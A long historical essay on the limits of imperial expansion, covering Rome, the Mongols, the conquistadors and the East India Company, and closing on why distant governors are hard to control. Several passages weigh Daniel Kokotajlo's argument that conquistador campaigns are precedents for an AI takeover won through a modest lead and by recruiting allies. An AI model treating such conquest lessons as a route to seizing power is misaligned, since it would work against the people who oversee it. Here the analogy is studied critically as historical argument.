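Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome's decline, counted Suetonius Paulinus and Agricola, both governors of Britain, among the commanders whom emperors held back in the middle of their victories. But we know the emperors' motives mostly from Tacitus, who disliked several of these emperors and had married Agricola's daughter. Claudius may simply have thought a German war was a bad idea while he was still conquering Britain.

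But the fear was reasonable. Generals with provincial armies took the throne in 69 and 193. This explanation also fits the table above fairly well, since emperors went in person to Britain, Dacia and Mesopotamia and could claim those victories themselves. Arabia and southern Scotland are exceptions, though annexing Arabia seems to have involved little fighting. Agricola is harder to explain, because he spent about seven years advancing through Britain before Domitian recalled him.

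If large conquests usually needed the emperor or a close relative in command, Rome could attempt only one or two at a time. That would slow expansion even when the army had enough men and money.

### Towns and surplus

Rome governed cheaply, with few officials of its own, because town councils run by local landowners collected taxes and kept order. Where there were no towns, Rome had to create them or use soldiers instead.

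Strabo writes that the Britons' forests "are their cities", because they felled trees to fence off large enclosures and lived there with their cattle for short periods. He says some of them knew nothing of farming, but he also lists grain, cattle, gold, silver and iron among the island's exports, so Britain clearly had something to tax. The Frisians paid their tribute in ox hides and revolted in AD 28 when a Roman officer demanded hides of an impossible size.

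The main problem with this explanation is that the Romans knew how to found towns. From the 1990s onwards, archaeologists at Waldgirmes, east of the Rhine, uncovered a Roman town of about 4 BCE, with a forum and pieces of a gilded bronze horse from a statue. It looks much more like the start of a civilian province than an army camp. Before 9 CE, Augustus therefore seems to have been willing to build the towns that Germany lacked, as Claudius and his successors later did in Britain.

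A shortage of towns can't explain why Rome stopped expanding in the east, though it may have made northern conquests slower and less profitable. Mesopotamia had been urban for more than three thousand years and produced a large surplus, yet Trajan couldn't hold it. He could tax its cities, but rebels could also defend them, and the neighboring Parthian Empire wanted them back.

### Did Rome plan its frontier?

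All of this matters to an argument that has divided historians since 1976, when the defence analyst Edward Luttwak published *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire*. Luttwak thought that the Romans had stopped at defensible frontiers as part of a coherent security policy. He reconstructed three systems from the layout of forts, roads and legions, with help from Tacitus and other writers:

- Until 68, client kingdoms absorbed attacks at the edge of the empire, which let a small army protect a large area.
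- From then until 211, Rome annexed territory up to defensible lines and tried to stop enemies before they crossed them.
- After the invasions of the third century, forts slowed attackers down until mobile armies could meet them inside the empire.

If Luttwak is right, Rome stopped expanding at least partly because it chose the frontiers that would be cheapest to defend. Benjamin Isaac, in *The Limits of Empire* (1990), replied that Roman troops in the East spent much of their time controlling the people they already ruled. He used the Talmud, soldiers' inscriptions from throughout the provinces, and evidence of garrisons in cities. He also found little in the written sources to suggest Parthia was a constant threat. Kagan accepts much of this but warns that Isaac sometimes generalises from Judaea, and the reviewer in The Past's *Rome* makes a similar complaint.

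C. R. Whittaker used evidence of trade and farming to argue that the frontier was a broad economic zone, which ended where the land became too poor to support more troops. His argument gives some support, at least in the north, to the idea that the empire stopped expanding for lack of surplus. Whittaker did not think a wall marked the end of Roman power, but other scholars have found that the Romans and their neighbours sometimes recognised a political border, even when trade carried on across it.

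Susan Mattern, in *Rome and the Enemy* (1999), relied more on what educated Romans wrote about war. She argued that emperors acted for honour, revenge and glory, which these Romans often wrote about, as well as for defence. Trajan's conquest of Dacia supports her argument. Rome already had a frontier on the Danube, but Trajan crossed it and took a large new province that troops then had to defend on several sides.

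A recent survey has added to the doubts about fixed defensive lines. In the 1930s, the French priest Antoine Poidebard photographed 116 Roman forts from an aeroplane over Syria and took them for a north–south barrier against the desert. Jesse Casana and colleagues (2023) searched declassified spy-satellite photographs of Syria and Iraq and found 396 more. The larger set ran mainly from east to west, which suggests that many of the forts protected travellers and trade. Few of the sites have reliable dates, though, so some may belong to other periods.

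Everett Wheeler argued in 1993 that the Romans did have words for strategy, against Isaac's claim that they lacked the concept. Kagan defends the idea of a Roman grand strategy by defining the term more loosely, as the way a state divides its resources among its aims. She argues that emperors did this whenever they moved legions from one frontier to another, even without a long-term plan. That seems right, and the transfer of legions from the Rhine to Britain is a good example. But it only shows that emperors made choices about the whole empire, and they could still choose to pursue glory. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, November 7, 2025*, the historian Bret Devereaux still described the debate as stuck.

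### Why one fixed limit doesn't fit

Distance from Rome does not by itself explain where the empire stopped expanding. If it did, Germany should have been easier to hold than Mesopotamia, because the Teutoburg Forest is about 1,200 kilometres from Rome in a straight line and Ctesiphon is nearly 3,000. Boulding's model does a little better if distance is measured from the frontier bases, but Rome had large armies on both the Rhine and the Euphrates.

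The timing of Rome's conquests and withdrawals is an even bigger problem for these explanations. Augustus left Britain alone, but Claudius invaded it less than thirty years after Augustus's death with much the same ships, weapons and number of legions. Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia within months of taking over Trajan's army, and Severus retook its northern part eighty years later. Technology and geography barely changed between these decisions, so neither can explain why the emperors chose differently.

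An emperor's need for a victory did change, as did which troops he could spare and whether the people he had just conquered were in revolt. Distance and the need for garrisons still mattered, because they made most new provinces not worth taking and left Rome exposed when two crises came at once, as happened in 9 CE and again in 117. A secure emperor could decide against expansion for these reasons, as Tiberius did. Claudius was less secure and invaded Britain despite them.

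## Why did the Mongol Empire stop expanding and break apart?

Genghis Khan united the tribes of Mongolia in 1206, and by 1279 his family ruled China, Persia, Russia and most of the land between them. Mongol armies also invaded Hungary, Syria, Japan, Vietnam and Java, but failed to hold any of them. From 1260 Genghis Khan's descendants fought each other, and the empire split into four khanates, each under its own branch of the family.

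### How the Mongols overcame distance

Mongol horses grazed along the way, so an army did not have to carry feed and could keep going as long as there was pasture. The steppe, a belt of grassland, runs almost unbroken from Mongolia to Hungary.

John Masson Smith explains in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* that the Mongols' horses were ponies, which can live on steppe grazing alone, unlike larger horses. But a pony of about 270 kilograms should carry only about 45, and most riders weighed half as much again, so each soldier took several ponies and rode them in turn. Rossabi (1994), in *All the Khan's Horses*, gives the usual number as three or four, and soldiers who invaded Syria in 1299 had orders to bring five. Smith estimates that ponies could keep up 24 kilometres a day. The cavalry of farming countries had larger horses and needed ox-wagons to carry fodder, which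 covered only 16 kilometres a day.

The Mongols could also move their base. According to *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses* (Smith, 2005), they had at least 150,000 troops in the Middle East by 1256, along with perhaps 600,000 women and children and 15 million animals. That was about as many people as had lived in Genghis Khan's homeland. In Boulding's terms, they had set up a second home base thousands of kilometres from the first.

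The Mongols built a relay post, with fresh horses at each station, to send orders over long distances. Marco Polo claimed that urgent messengers in Kublai's China could ride 400 kilometres in a day, four times as far as a rider could go without relays. The network was much thinner elsewhere. Plano Carpini, a papal envoy who crossed the empire in the 1240s, often had to sleep in the snow.

Grazing let Mongol armies travel far while avoiding most of the usual loss of strength, but an army could only be as large as the local grass and water allowed. This limit was rarely a problem on the steppe, though it became one when the Mongols wanted to keep a large army together elsewhere.

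### Why did the Mongols leave Hungary in 1242?

Batu, a grandson of Genghis Khan, invaded Hungary in March 1241 and destroyed its main army at Mohi in April. The Mongols then occupied the country east of the Danube and set up an administration there. In early 1242 the river froze and they crossed into western Hungary. By the end of March they were leaving, for reasons historians still dispute.

Carpini attributed Batu's withdrawal to the death of the great khan, Ögedei, in December 1241. Denis Sinor, a historian of Inner Asia, objected in 1972 that Batu never went back to Mongolia to help elect a successor. Stephen Haw has since argued that Batu withdrew to obstruct the election of Ögedei's son Güyük. Batu and Güyük had quarrelled during the campaign, and Batu could delay a decision by staying away from the assembly while remaining close enough to influence it.

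Pow (2020), in *Conquest and Withdrawal*, doubts that the news arrived in time. A messenger had at most 110 days to travel from Mongolia to Hungary in winter. Carpini spent about 142 days travelling just between Kiev and Mongolia, and the journey of another friar, William of Rubruck, implies about 174 days for the full distance.

However, these were envoys, and a courier could have travelled faster. Hungary is about 6,000 kilometres from Mongolia in a straight line, so the news had to cover about 55 kilometres of that a day, which seems possible even with a patchy relay. Pow also cites the official Yuan history, which gives more than 200 days for urgent relay travel from Beijing to Batu's lands. But that is under 30 kilometres a day in a straight line, which seems very slow for riders with fresh horses. The timing makes Carpini's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

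Sinor's own explanation was that Hungary had too little grass. He divided the area of the Hungarian plain by the land one horse needs for a year, then divided the result by the number of horses per rider. Pow quotes the calculation as Sinor published it in 1972 and again in 1999:

| Step | 1972 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing land | 100,000 km² (24,710,400 acres) | 42,000 km² (10,378,425 acres) |
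| Land per horse per year | 120 acres | 25 acres |
| Horses the plain could feed | 205,920 | about 415,136 |
| Horses per rider | 3 | 5 |
| Riders the plain could support | 68,640 | 83,027 |

Both answers are well below the usual estimate of about 130,000 for Batu's army. But Sinor changed every input between the two versions, and the changes happened to cancel out. The plain could support 329,000 riders if we combine his larger area with his lower figures for land per horse and horses per rider, or 17,000 if we combine his smaller area with his higher figures. We can't tell from a range this wide whether Batu ran out of grass.

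Later livestock counts suggest that Sinor's estimates were much too low. In 1861, six communities on about 1 percent of the plain kept cattle, horses and sheep equivalent to about 95,000 horses, not counting their pigs. That is almost half of Sinor's first estimate for the entire plain. Land use changed over six centuries, so the medieval plain may have supported fewer animals, but the density would have to be more than 40 times lower than in 1861 to match his estimate. Fletcher objected more broadly that the Mongols rode through the rice paddies of southern China, where pasture was also poor.

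Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*, attributed the withdrawal to the weather in 1242. Tree rings from the Alps and Carpathians point to warm summers from 1238 to 1241 and a sharp cooling in 1242, and a separate reconstruction of soil moisture indicates a change from dry to wet. They argued that melting snow and rain turned much of the Hungarian plain to marsh, which reduced grazing and slowed the cavalry. Chroniclers report that the thaw kept the Mongols from taking Székesfehérvár and that deep mud protected Trogir, on the Croatian coast.

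Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate of doubt*, replied that wet springs are good for Hungarian grass and that crops from 1921 to 2010 did better in wetter years. They noted that Székesfehérvár always stood among marshes and that Trogir is an island in the sea. Contemporary writers blamed the invasion for the famine that followed, because farmers had been unable to plant or harvest. King Béla IV of Hungary told the pope that the Mongols could settle there "marvellously well".

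Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2017), in *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’*, dismissed King Béla's letter as a political document, which is fair, since he wanted help and had reason to make the danger sound serious. They also objected that modern harvests came from drained land, and that a wet year could be good for crops but bad for cavalry.

The tree-ring reconstructions used to support the climate explanation cover June to August, but the Mongols were leaving Hungary by the end of March 1242, so a cold, wet summer that year can't have influenced Batu's decision. For the winter and early spring, the explanation depends on the chronicles, which mention mud at a couple of sieges but never give it as a reason for leaving. The unusual wetness of 1242 was also confined to an area that included north-western Hungary but not most of the plain.

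Stone fortresses better explain the trouble the Mongols had west of the Danube. The defenders of Esztergom's citadel and Pannonhalma abbey held out, and Pinke and colleagues find that the sources credit the defenders, not the weather. Hungarian troops had also delayed the Mongols' crossing of the Danube for months, partly by breaking the ice. Still, the Mongols took many walled cities in China when they had enough time and engineers, so the castles probably made western Hungary harder, but not impossible, to conquer.

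None of this explains why Batu also gave up the east, which he had already conquered and begun to govern. A political crisis at home would explain his withdrawal if he heard about the crisis in time. Perhaps he never meant to stay, but then it is odd that he set up an administration.

### Ain Jalut and the limits of Syria

In 1260 Hülegü, a brother of the great khan Möngke, invaded Syria with a nominal 60,000 cavalry. He took Aleppo, and Damascus surrendered. That spring he withdrew most of his army, leaving one tumen, a unit of nominally 10,000 men. In September the Mamluks, slave-soldiers who had taken power in Egypt, defeated this force at Ain Jalut in Palestine. Older histories gave the Mamluks 120,000 men against 10,000 Mongols, but Smith traces the larger figure to a mistranslation of 12,000.

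Historians usually attribute Hülegü's withdrawal from Syria to Möngke's death in 1259 and the struggle over the succession. Smith (1984) rejects this account in *Ayn Jalut* and thinks Hülegü left because his horses could not spend the summer there. Hülegü himself blamed a shortage of pasture and fodder, but he may have preferred that explanation to admitting that he was worried about his relatives.

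Smith's best evidence comes from 1299, when Hülegü's great-grandson Ghazan invaded with 65,000 men and about 325,000 ponies. Ghazan beat the Mamluks and then took most of his army out of Syria anyway. Smith calculated how long it could have stayed. The ponies needed about 6 million litres of water a day. In the dry season, he estimated, the rivers at Aleppo and Damascus carried only about 3 and 4 million, so the army could stay together only near the Orontes, around Homs and Hama. The grazing land there covered some 4,100 square kilometres and might produce 60 tonnes of dry grass per square kilometre a year. Each pony ate 4.2 kilograms a day, so the grass would last

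(4,100 × 60,000) / (325,000 × 4.2) ≈ 180 days

Ghazan reached the area on 20 December, so he would have run out in June. He could then have left or split up his army, which would have let the Mamluks attack it piece by piece.

Reuven Amitai-Preiss, a historian of the Mamluk–Mongol war, thought Smith had exaggerated these problems. Syria as a whole had plenty of pasture, other nomads lived there, and the Mongols kept coming back. He credited the Mamluks with holding them off. The Mamluks fought desperately because they would have lost everything if defeated, and their sultan Baybars enlarged the army from about 10,000 cavalry to 30,000 or more. Baybars also built frontier fortresses and a network of spies. In addition, the Mongols were often busy fighting each other.

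Smith accepts that Syria had enough grass in total, but says the Mongols couldn't use all of it while keeping their army together. This is a good reply, but his numbers are less certain than they look. He had no dry-season figures for two of the three rivers, so he assumed their flow fell by half, as it did at Damascus. He also based his grass yield on good pastures in Inner Asia and left out any fodder the army could have seized.

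The two accounts mostly explain different things. Smith explains why a large Mongol army could not stay in Syria through the summer, and Amitai-Preiss explains why the smaller force it left behind was not enough to hold the region. If Egypt had been weak, those 10,000 men might have held it. A shortage of pasture can't explain the Mongol defeat at Homs in 1281, when the Mamluks beat a full invading army of perhaps 40,000 to 50,000. Smith blames that defeat on confused command and an injury to the Mongol prince.

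### Japan, Vietnam and Java

Lack of pasture explains less of Kublai's failures overseas and in the tropics. He sent fleets against Japan in 1274 and 1281. Storms damaged both, and the second had already failed for weeks to break out of its landing areas. The Mongols invaded northern Vietnam three times between 1257 and 1288 and took the capital each time, but the Vietnamese withdrew and attacked their supplies while heat and disease weakened the troops. In 1288 the Vietnamese used stakes in a river to trap the departing fleet. On Java in 1293, a local prince used Kublai's expedition to defeat his rival and then attacked it.

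The Mongols' main advantages were useless at sea and weak in the jungle. Kublai had to rely on Chinese and Korean ships and on infantry who needed rations, so he faced the same supply problems as any other ruler. Vietnam's rulers did pay him some tribute to avoid another invasion.

### How the empire broke apart

The Mongols had no fixed rule of succession. A khan's eldest son, youngest son, brother or chosen heir could each claim the throne. In *The Mongols: Ecological and Social Perspectives* (1986), the historian Joseph Fletcher called this tanistry, a term from Celtic history for the principle that the most capable member of the ruling family should inherit. Relatives rarely agreed on who that was, so a candidate had to build a coalition or fight. Fletcher thought this made the empire fragile because its power was "so closely tied to the ruler's person".

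An assembly of princes and commanders, the quriltai, then had to elect the new khan. Gathering it could take years, particularly if a powerful prince refused to come, as Batu did after Ögedei's death. Güyük became khan only in 1246 and died in 1248, and Möngke succeeded him in 1251. The empire had no great khan for nearly eight of the eighteen years between the deaths of Ögedei and Möngke.

Each branch of the family also had its own power base. Genghis Khan had given his sons shares of his people, troops and pastures. The descendants of Jochi, the eldest, held the western steppe, where Batu's khanate became known as the Golden Horde. Chagatai's descendants held much of Central Asia, Ögedei's had lands to the east of them, and the descendants of Tolui, the youngest, inherited the Mongolian homeland and most of the army. The princes thought of the empire as family property, and each branch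 kept its own soldiers even if it lost the throne.

In 1251 Batu helped Möngke, a son of Tolui, take the throne from Ögedei's line. Möngke executed many of his opponents and sent his brothers Hülegü and Kublai to command in the Middle East and China. After Möngke died, Kublai had himself elected to succeed him in northern China in 1260, and their youngest brother, Ariq Böke, held a rival assembly in Mongolia. Ariq Böke's capital, Karakorum, depended on Chinese grain, which Kublai cut off. Ariq Böke sent a cousin, Alghu, to collect supplies from Central Asia, but Alghu kept them and changed sides. Ariq Böke surrendered in 1264.

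By then Hülegü was at war with Batu's brother Berke, who ruled the Golden Horde. Berke and the other descendants of Jochi believed that Genghis Khan had left them much of the Middle East, including the rich pastures of Azerbaijan. Hülegü had conquered the region as Möngke's general, but now claimed it for his own family. His state became the Ilkhanate.

Hülegü produced a document that granted him the territory. Smith believes Möngke had issued it secretly to avoid offending Batu. Peter Jackson, in *The Dissolution of the Mongol Empire* (1978), argues that it must have come from Kublai, because Hülegü showed it only just before the war, some time after Möngke's death. If Jackson is right, the two wars were closely connected, because Kublai was giving away land that the Golden Horde claimed at a time when Kublai needed allies against Ariq Böke.

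### Had the empire reached its limit, or lost its unity?

Rivalry with the Golden Horde seems to have limited the troops the Ilkhans could send to Syria. The Mongols thought they needed six tumens to overwhelm the Mamluks. The Ilkhans had five or six in Azerbaijan, within reach of Syria, but had to keep at least four ready in case the Golden Horde attacked, which left one or two at most. Military History Now's *Breaking the Mongols* (2023) likewise blames the war with Berke, the Golden Horde's khan, along with local revolts, for the two-decade gap before the next major invasion. The Golden Horde also let traders sell Egypt the young Turkic slaves whom the Mamluks trained as soldiers.

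Ghazan was able to gather 65,000 men and win while the Golden Horde was fighting a civil war from 1299 to 1303, so their quarrel with the Horde does seem to have been holding the Ilkhans back. But Ghazan still left Syria within months, as Hülegü had done. A united Mongol Empire would have defeated the Mamluks more often and might eventually have broken their power in Egypt, but its armies would still have been short of water in Syria in July.

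Further conquest did not always need a united empire. Kublai conquered southern China by 1279, well after the split, with the soldiers, ships and taxes of the north. Peace with his cousins would not have helped him much in Japan or Java, where he needed better fleets rather than the horsemen they could offer. It is harder to judge whether unity would have mattered in Europe. The Golden Horde attacked Hungary again in 1285 and Poland in 1287 without conquering either. It was acting alone, which may explain the failures, but Hungary had also built many more stone castles since Batu's invasion.

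The way the Mongols overcame distance also made it harder for them to stay united. They sent a prince to a far country with troops, families and herds, and after a few years he could support his army without help from Mongolia. He then had much less reason to obey a great khan, especially one whose election he disputed. Hülegü, for example, set out for the Middle East in the 1250s as his brother's general, and his descendants ruled there until 1335.

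## How did small forces conquer countries far from home?

The Mongols overcame distance by moving whole armies, with their families and herds, into the countries they meant to rule. Some European expeditions conquered large countries overseas with a few hundred or a few thousand soldiers. If armies weaken as they travel, these forces should have arrived almost powerless.

Hernán Cortés invaded the Aztec Empire in Mexico in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in Peru in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Robert Clive was an officer of the English East India Company, a trading company with its own army. In 1757 he defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey.

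| Conquest | Force from abroad | Distance | Local allies or recruits | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | about 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | 9,000 km from Spain, 1,500 km from western Cuba | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | 28 months to take the capital |
| Pizarro in Peru | 168 | 9,000 km from Spain, 1,800 km from Panama | no reliable count | a year from seizing the emperor to taking the capital |
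| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | usually about 1,000 | about 20,000 km by sea | no reliable count | 1506 to 1515 |
| The Company in Bengal | under 1,000 Europeans at Plassey | about 20,000 km by sea | about 2,100 Indian soldiers, and a large part of the nawab's army stood aside | months to win at Plassey, 8 more years to gain the right to tax |

The figures for Pizarro's and Afonso's forces come from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, warned that he was not a historian, and he worked mainly from Wikipedia. He says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed in his attack on Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

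Cortés and Pizarro set out from Spanish colonies, so they were closer to a base than the distance from Spain suggests. Most of their route was also by sea, where armies lose little strength. Afonso mostly stayed on the coast, so he rarely had to march inland, where armies lose more. But a nearby base doesn't explain how Pizarro's 168 men could bring down an inland empire of millions.

### A modest lead in technology and cunning

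Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology and somewhat better strategy and diplomacy. He was arguing that an AI system might take over the world without first being stronger than everyone else combined. The Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel armour, horses or guns, but they could still kill the men who used them. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did.

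Kokotajlo argues that equipment was not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country better. He thinks the Europeans' advantage was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent decades building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Their opponents had never dealt with people like them and often misjudged them. For example, the Inca emperor Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his retinue and took him hostage.

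In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put more weight on diplomacy. A conqueror can start small because each victory brings in allies for the next battle, who may include the beaten rival. He also conceded that the Spanish were nearly destroyed several times, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

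This explanation seems better than the one based on technology, but "cunning" is hard to test. If we call the conquerors' diplomacy cunning because it worked, cunning will always seem to explain their success. The explanation also credits them with decisions that other people made.

### Who fought for Cortés?

Tlaxcala, a state east of the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, had resisted the empire for decades. Its people and their Otomi allies fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that they supplied tens of thousands of warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat. Cortés needed all of these in 1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out with heavy losses.

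The historian Matthew Restall estimates in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the besiegers. He counts about 1,000 Spaniards at the end of the siege, which would mean a besieging force of more than 100,000. *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, in the history magazine *Origins*, gives "a few thousand Spaniards". But even 3,000 Spaniards beside 80,000 allies would have made up less than 4 percent of the army.

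Most of the allies were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. Cortés's army grew and shrank with his chances of winning. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on the main temple, and tens of thousands of allies went home. They came back in July, when the city was close to falling. This fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest as a process in which victories make further victories easier, but it also shows that such an army can disappear quickly.

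The Times Higher Education review *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, since few modern readers believe the cruder myths about the conquest. This is a fair criticism of his framing, but it does not affect the numbers.

The Spanish still mattered despite their small numbers. Tlaxcala had held out against Tenochtitlan but had been unable to conquer it. The Spanish added horsemen, cannon and 13 boats to fight on the lake around the city, and they gave the empire's enemies a reason to attack together. The Spanish and their allies probably could not have won the siege without each other.

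The surviving accounts also come from people with something to gain. Spanish veterans exaggerated their own part to win rewards from the king. Later in the century the Tlaxcalans wanted privileges from Spain, so their *Historia de Tlaxcala* depicts locals bringing turkeys to Cortés at a place where other sources record fighting. The Huamantla Map, made by the Otomi, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people in the same campaign.

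### How complete were the conquests?

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after arriving, but Restall argues that when Tenochtitlan surrendered, the empire had fallen apart and two native states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were well placed to dominate the region. Spanish and native armies campaigned in and around the old empire for another 26 years. In Peru, Pizarro ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a large rebellion. The Spanish also fought each other there and did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

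A small force could take a capital in a year or two, but controlling the country took decades and many more people. Afonso de Albuquerque never tried to conquer the interior, and the British victory at Plassey only put a friendly nawab on the throne of Bengal.

Carballo argues that the Spanish, who began as the smaller partner, ended up ruling their allies because the two sides understood the alliance differently. Mesoamerican empires usually took tribute and left a city's politics, religion and economy alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect direct rule. They did win partial self-government for the rest of the century, and they kept fighting in Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Reinforcements from overseas must have mattered too, because the Spanish could replace their losses while epidemics kept killing their allies.

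### Did disease do most of the work?

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay replied that the main reason for the conquests was smallpox and other Old World diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity. Kokotajlo at first partly agreed and added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and taken the emperor Moctezuma hostage, so it can't explain how he got that far. It did weaken Tenochtitlan before and during the siege, though it killed people on both sides. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro invaded, and his sons Atahualpa and Huascar fought a civil war over the throne. Disease therefore helped create the division that Pizarro used.

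Kokotajlo points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He also argues that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, the empire would still have been far stronger than the invaders. But an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its generals, tax collectors and chain of command, leaving the survivors unable to use the strength they have left.

He seems to have dropped his qualification too quickly. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, Cortés found an empire full of resentful subjects, and Clive fought in Bengal after the Mughal Empire had lost control of most of India. Afonso is the exception, but he took ports rather than whole countries.

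### Strength that does not have to travel

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed a general theory of how so few Europeans had managed to rule Africa and Asia. He argued that local collaborators made empires possible, kept them going and finally ended them by withdrawing their help. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues call this argument partly a truism but note that most earlier historians had ignored it.

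A small addition to Boulding's model shows why local help matters so much. Suppose an invading force arrives with strength f, its opponent has strength b, and r of the opponent's strength changes sides. The invader now has f + r against b − r, and it is stronger if

r > (b − f) / 2

In the earlier example, A's army reached B's base with a strength of 20 and could not beat B's 40. If just over a quarter of B's strength defects to A, A wins. An army that arrives with a strength of only 1 needs more than 19.5 to defect, or almost half. If that army's allies come from outside B's state, as the Tlaxcalans did, B loses nothing when they join, so it needs more than 39 from them.

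A tiny force can tip the balance only where local strength is divided fairly evenly or the country it attacks has powerful enemies nearby. It must also have something to offer local allies. Cortés offered Tlaxcala help against an old enemy. Clive offered the throne of Bengal to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, whose troops stood aside at Plassey. The nizam of Hyderabad, in southern India, cooperated with the British on condition that they supply troops he could use against his Indian rivals.

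After 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, the Company could pay for Indian soldiers with Indian money. By the early nineteenth century it had well over 100,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and used them to conquer much of the rest of the country. Bengal had become a base in its own right, so the distance to Britain mattered less with each new province. (Whether the directors in London could control such an army is another matter.)

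Collaborators did not have to like the invaders. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s, but he also described how the Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal of its wealth. Bührer and colleagues criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites and for dividing people too neatly into colonisers and colonised. They also warn that official documents recording local consent may omit the threats that produced it.

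### Do conquerors need friends beforehand?

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald argued that conquest is easiest when the invader already has many ties with local elites and those elites have few ties with each other. The invader can then find reliable collaborators more easily, and the elites have more trouble organising resistance. He tested this on British campaigns in India from 1798 to 1805, and on later ones in South Africa and Nigeria.

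His reviewers in McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (2015) found his argument about division more convincing than the one about prior ties. Peter Liberman noted that the British had few ties in the Niger Delta but still conquered its divided peoples. In the Indian state of Awadh, members of the royal family knew each other well, yet they competed for British help when the ruler died in 1797. Adria Lawrence added that conquest can destroy trust, as the French found in Morocco when they began to act against the sultan's interests.

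MacDonald replied that most collaborators had known the British long before the conquest, and that ties are hard to create quickly. This seems true of India, where the Company had traded for more than a century before Plassey. Mexico is a hard case for the theory, which MacDonald developed for the nineteenth century. Cortés had no ties there when he landed. He gained his most important ally within months, after the Tlaxcalans had seen in a few battles how useful his men could be.

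Technology also deserves more weight than MacDonald gives it. Liberman points out that almost half of the conquests since 1815 outside the core of the international system happened in the 1880s and 1890s, just after European armies acquired much better rifles. Social ties are unlikely to have changed everywhere at once. Ethiopia had a large stock of modern rifles of its own when it defeated Italy in 1896.

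Division can also make a country harder to conquer. Lawrence suggests that an invader may have to fight a long campaign against each separate group with its own fighters, while a united country can surrender all at once, as France did in 1940. Spain's experience in South America supports this. Pizarro could give orders through a captured emperor because the Incas were used to obeying one. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no such ruler, and most of them stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s.

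### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that three such conquests launched from the same small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved.

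Two of those failures are useful comparisons because their leaders had much the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico eight years earlier, led about 300 men into Florida. Only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks decided these wars. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and tried seizing chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. He and about half of his men died on the expedition, which conquered nothing. The region had no emperor whose capture would have given an invader control of it, and no treasury or store of food large enough to keep an army for long.

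Counting only expeditions that reached a rich empire makes the method look more reliable than it was and leaves out places where an empire was too strong to attack. Other invaders failed because they could not find enough local help. MacDonald blames a lack of dependable allies, along with supply problems and local resistance, for the surrender of General Burgoyne's British army at Saratoga in 1777. The help Burgoyne expected from loyal colonists never came, and his Native American allies left when the campaign went badly.

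The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, partly in Bengal, and lost. It had to ask the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. In 1757 the Company won at Plassey, though Britain was just as far away. Its troops had improved by then, but they also faced a single province whose commanders were willing to change sides.

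## Why are distant governors hard to control?

The East India Company's directors did not order the conquest of Bengal. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so Clive had defeated the nawab and replaced him before the directors could send instructions about it.

Distant governors are hard to control because their aims differ from the ruler's and the ruler cannot fully observe what they do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the ruler is the principal and the governor is the agent. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson explains in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) that the problem arises only when both conditions hold. A ruler has little to fear from a governor who shares his aims, and he could correct a selfish one if he saw everything that governor did.

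### When does honesty pay?

Suppose a governor can steal 100. The ruler catches him with probability p, in which case he keeps the money but loses his post, which is worth R to him. An honest governor has R. One who steals can expect 100 + (1 − p)R. Honesty therefore pays if

pR ≥ 100

| Chance of catching him (p) | Value the post must have (R) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
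| 0.05 | 2,000 |

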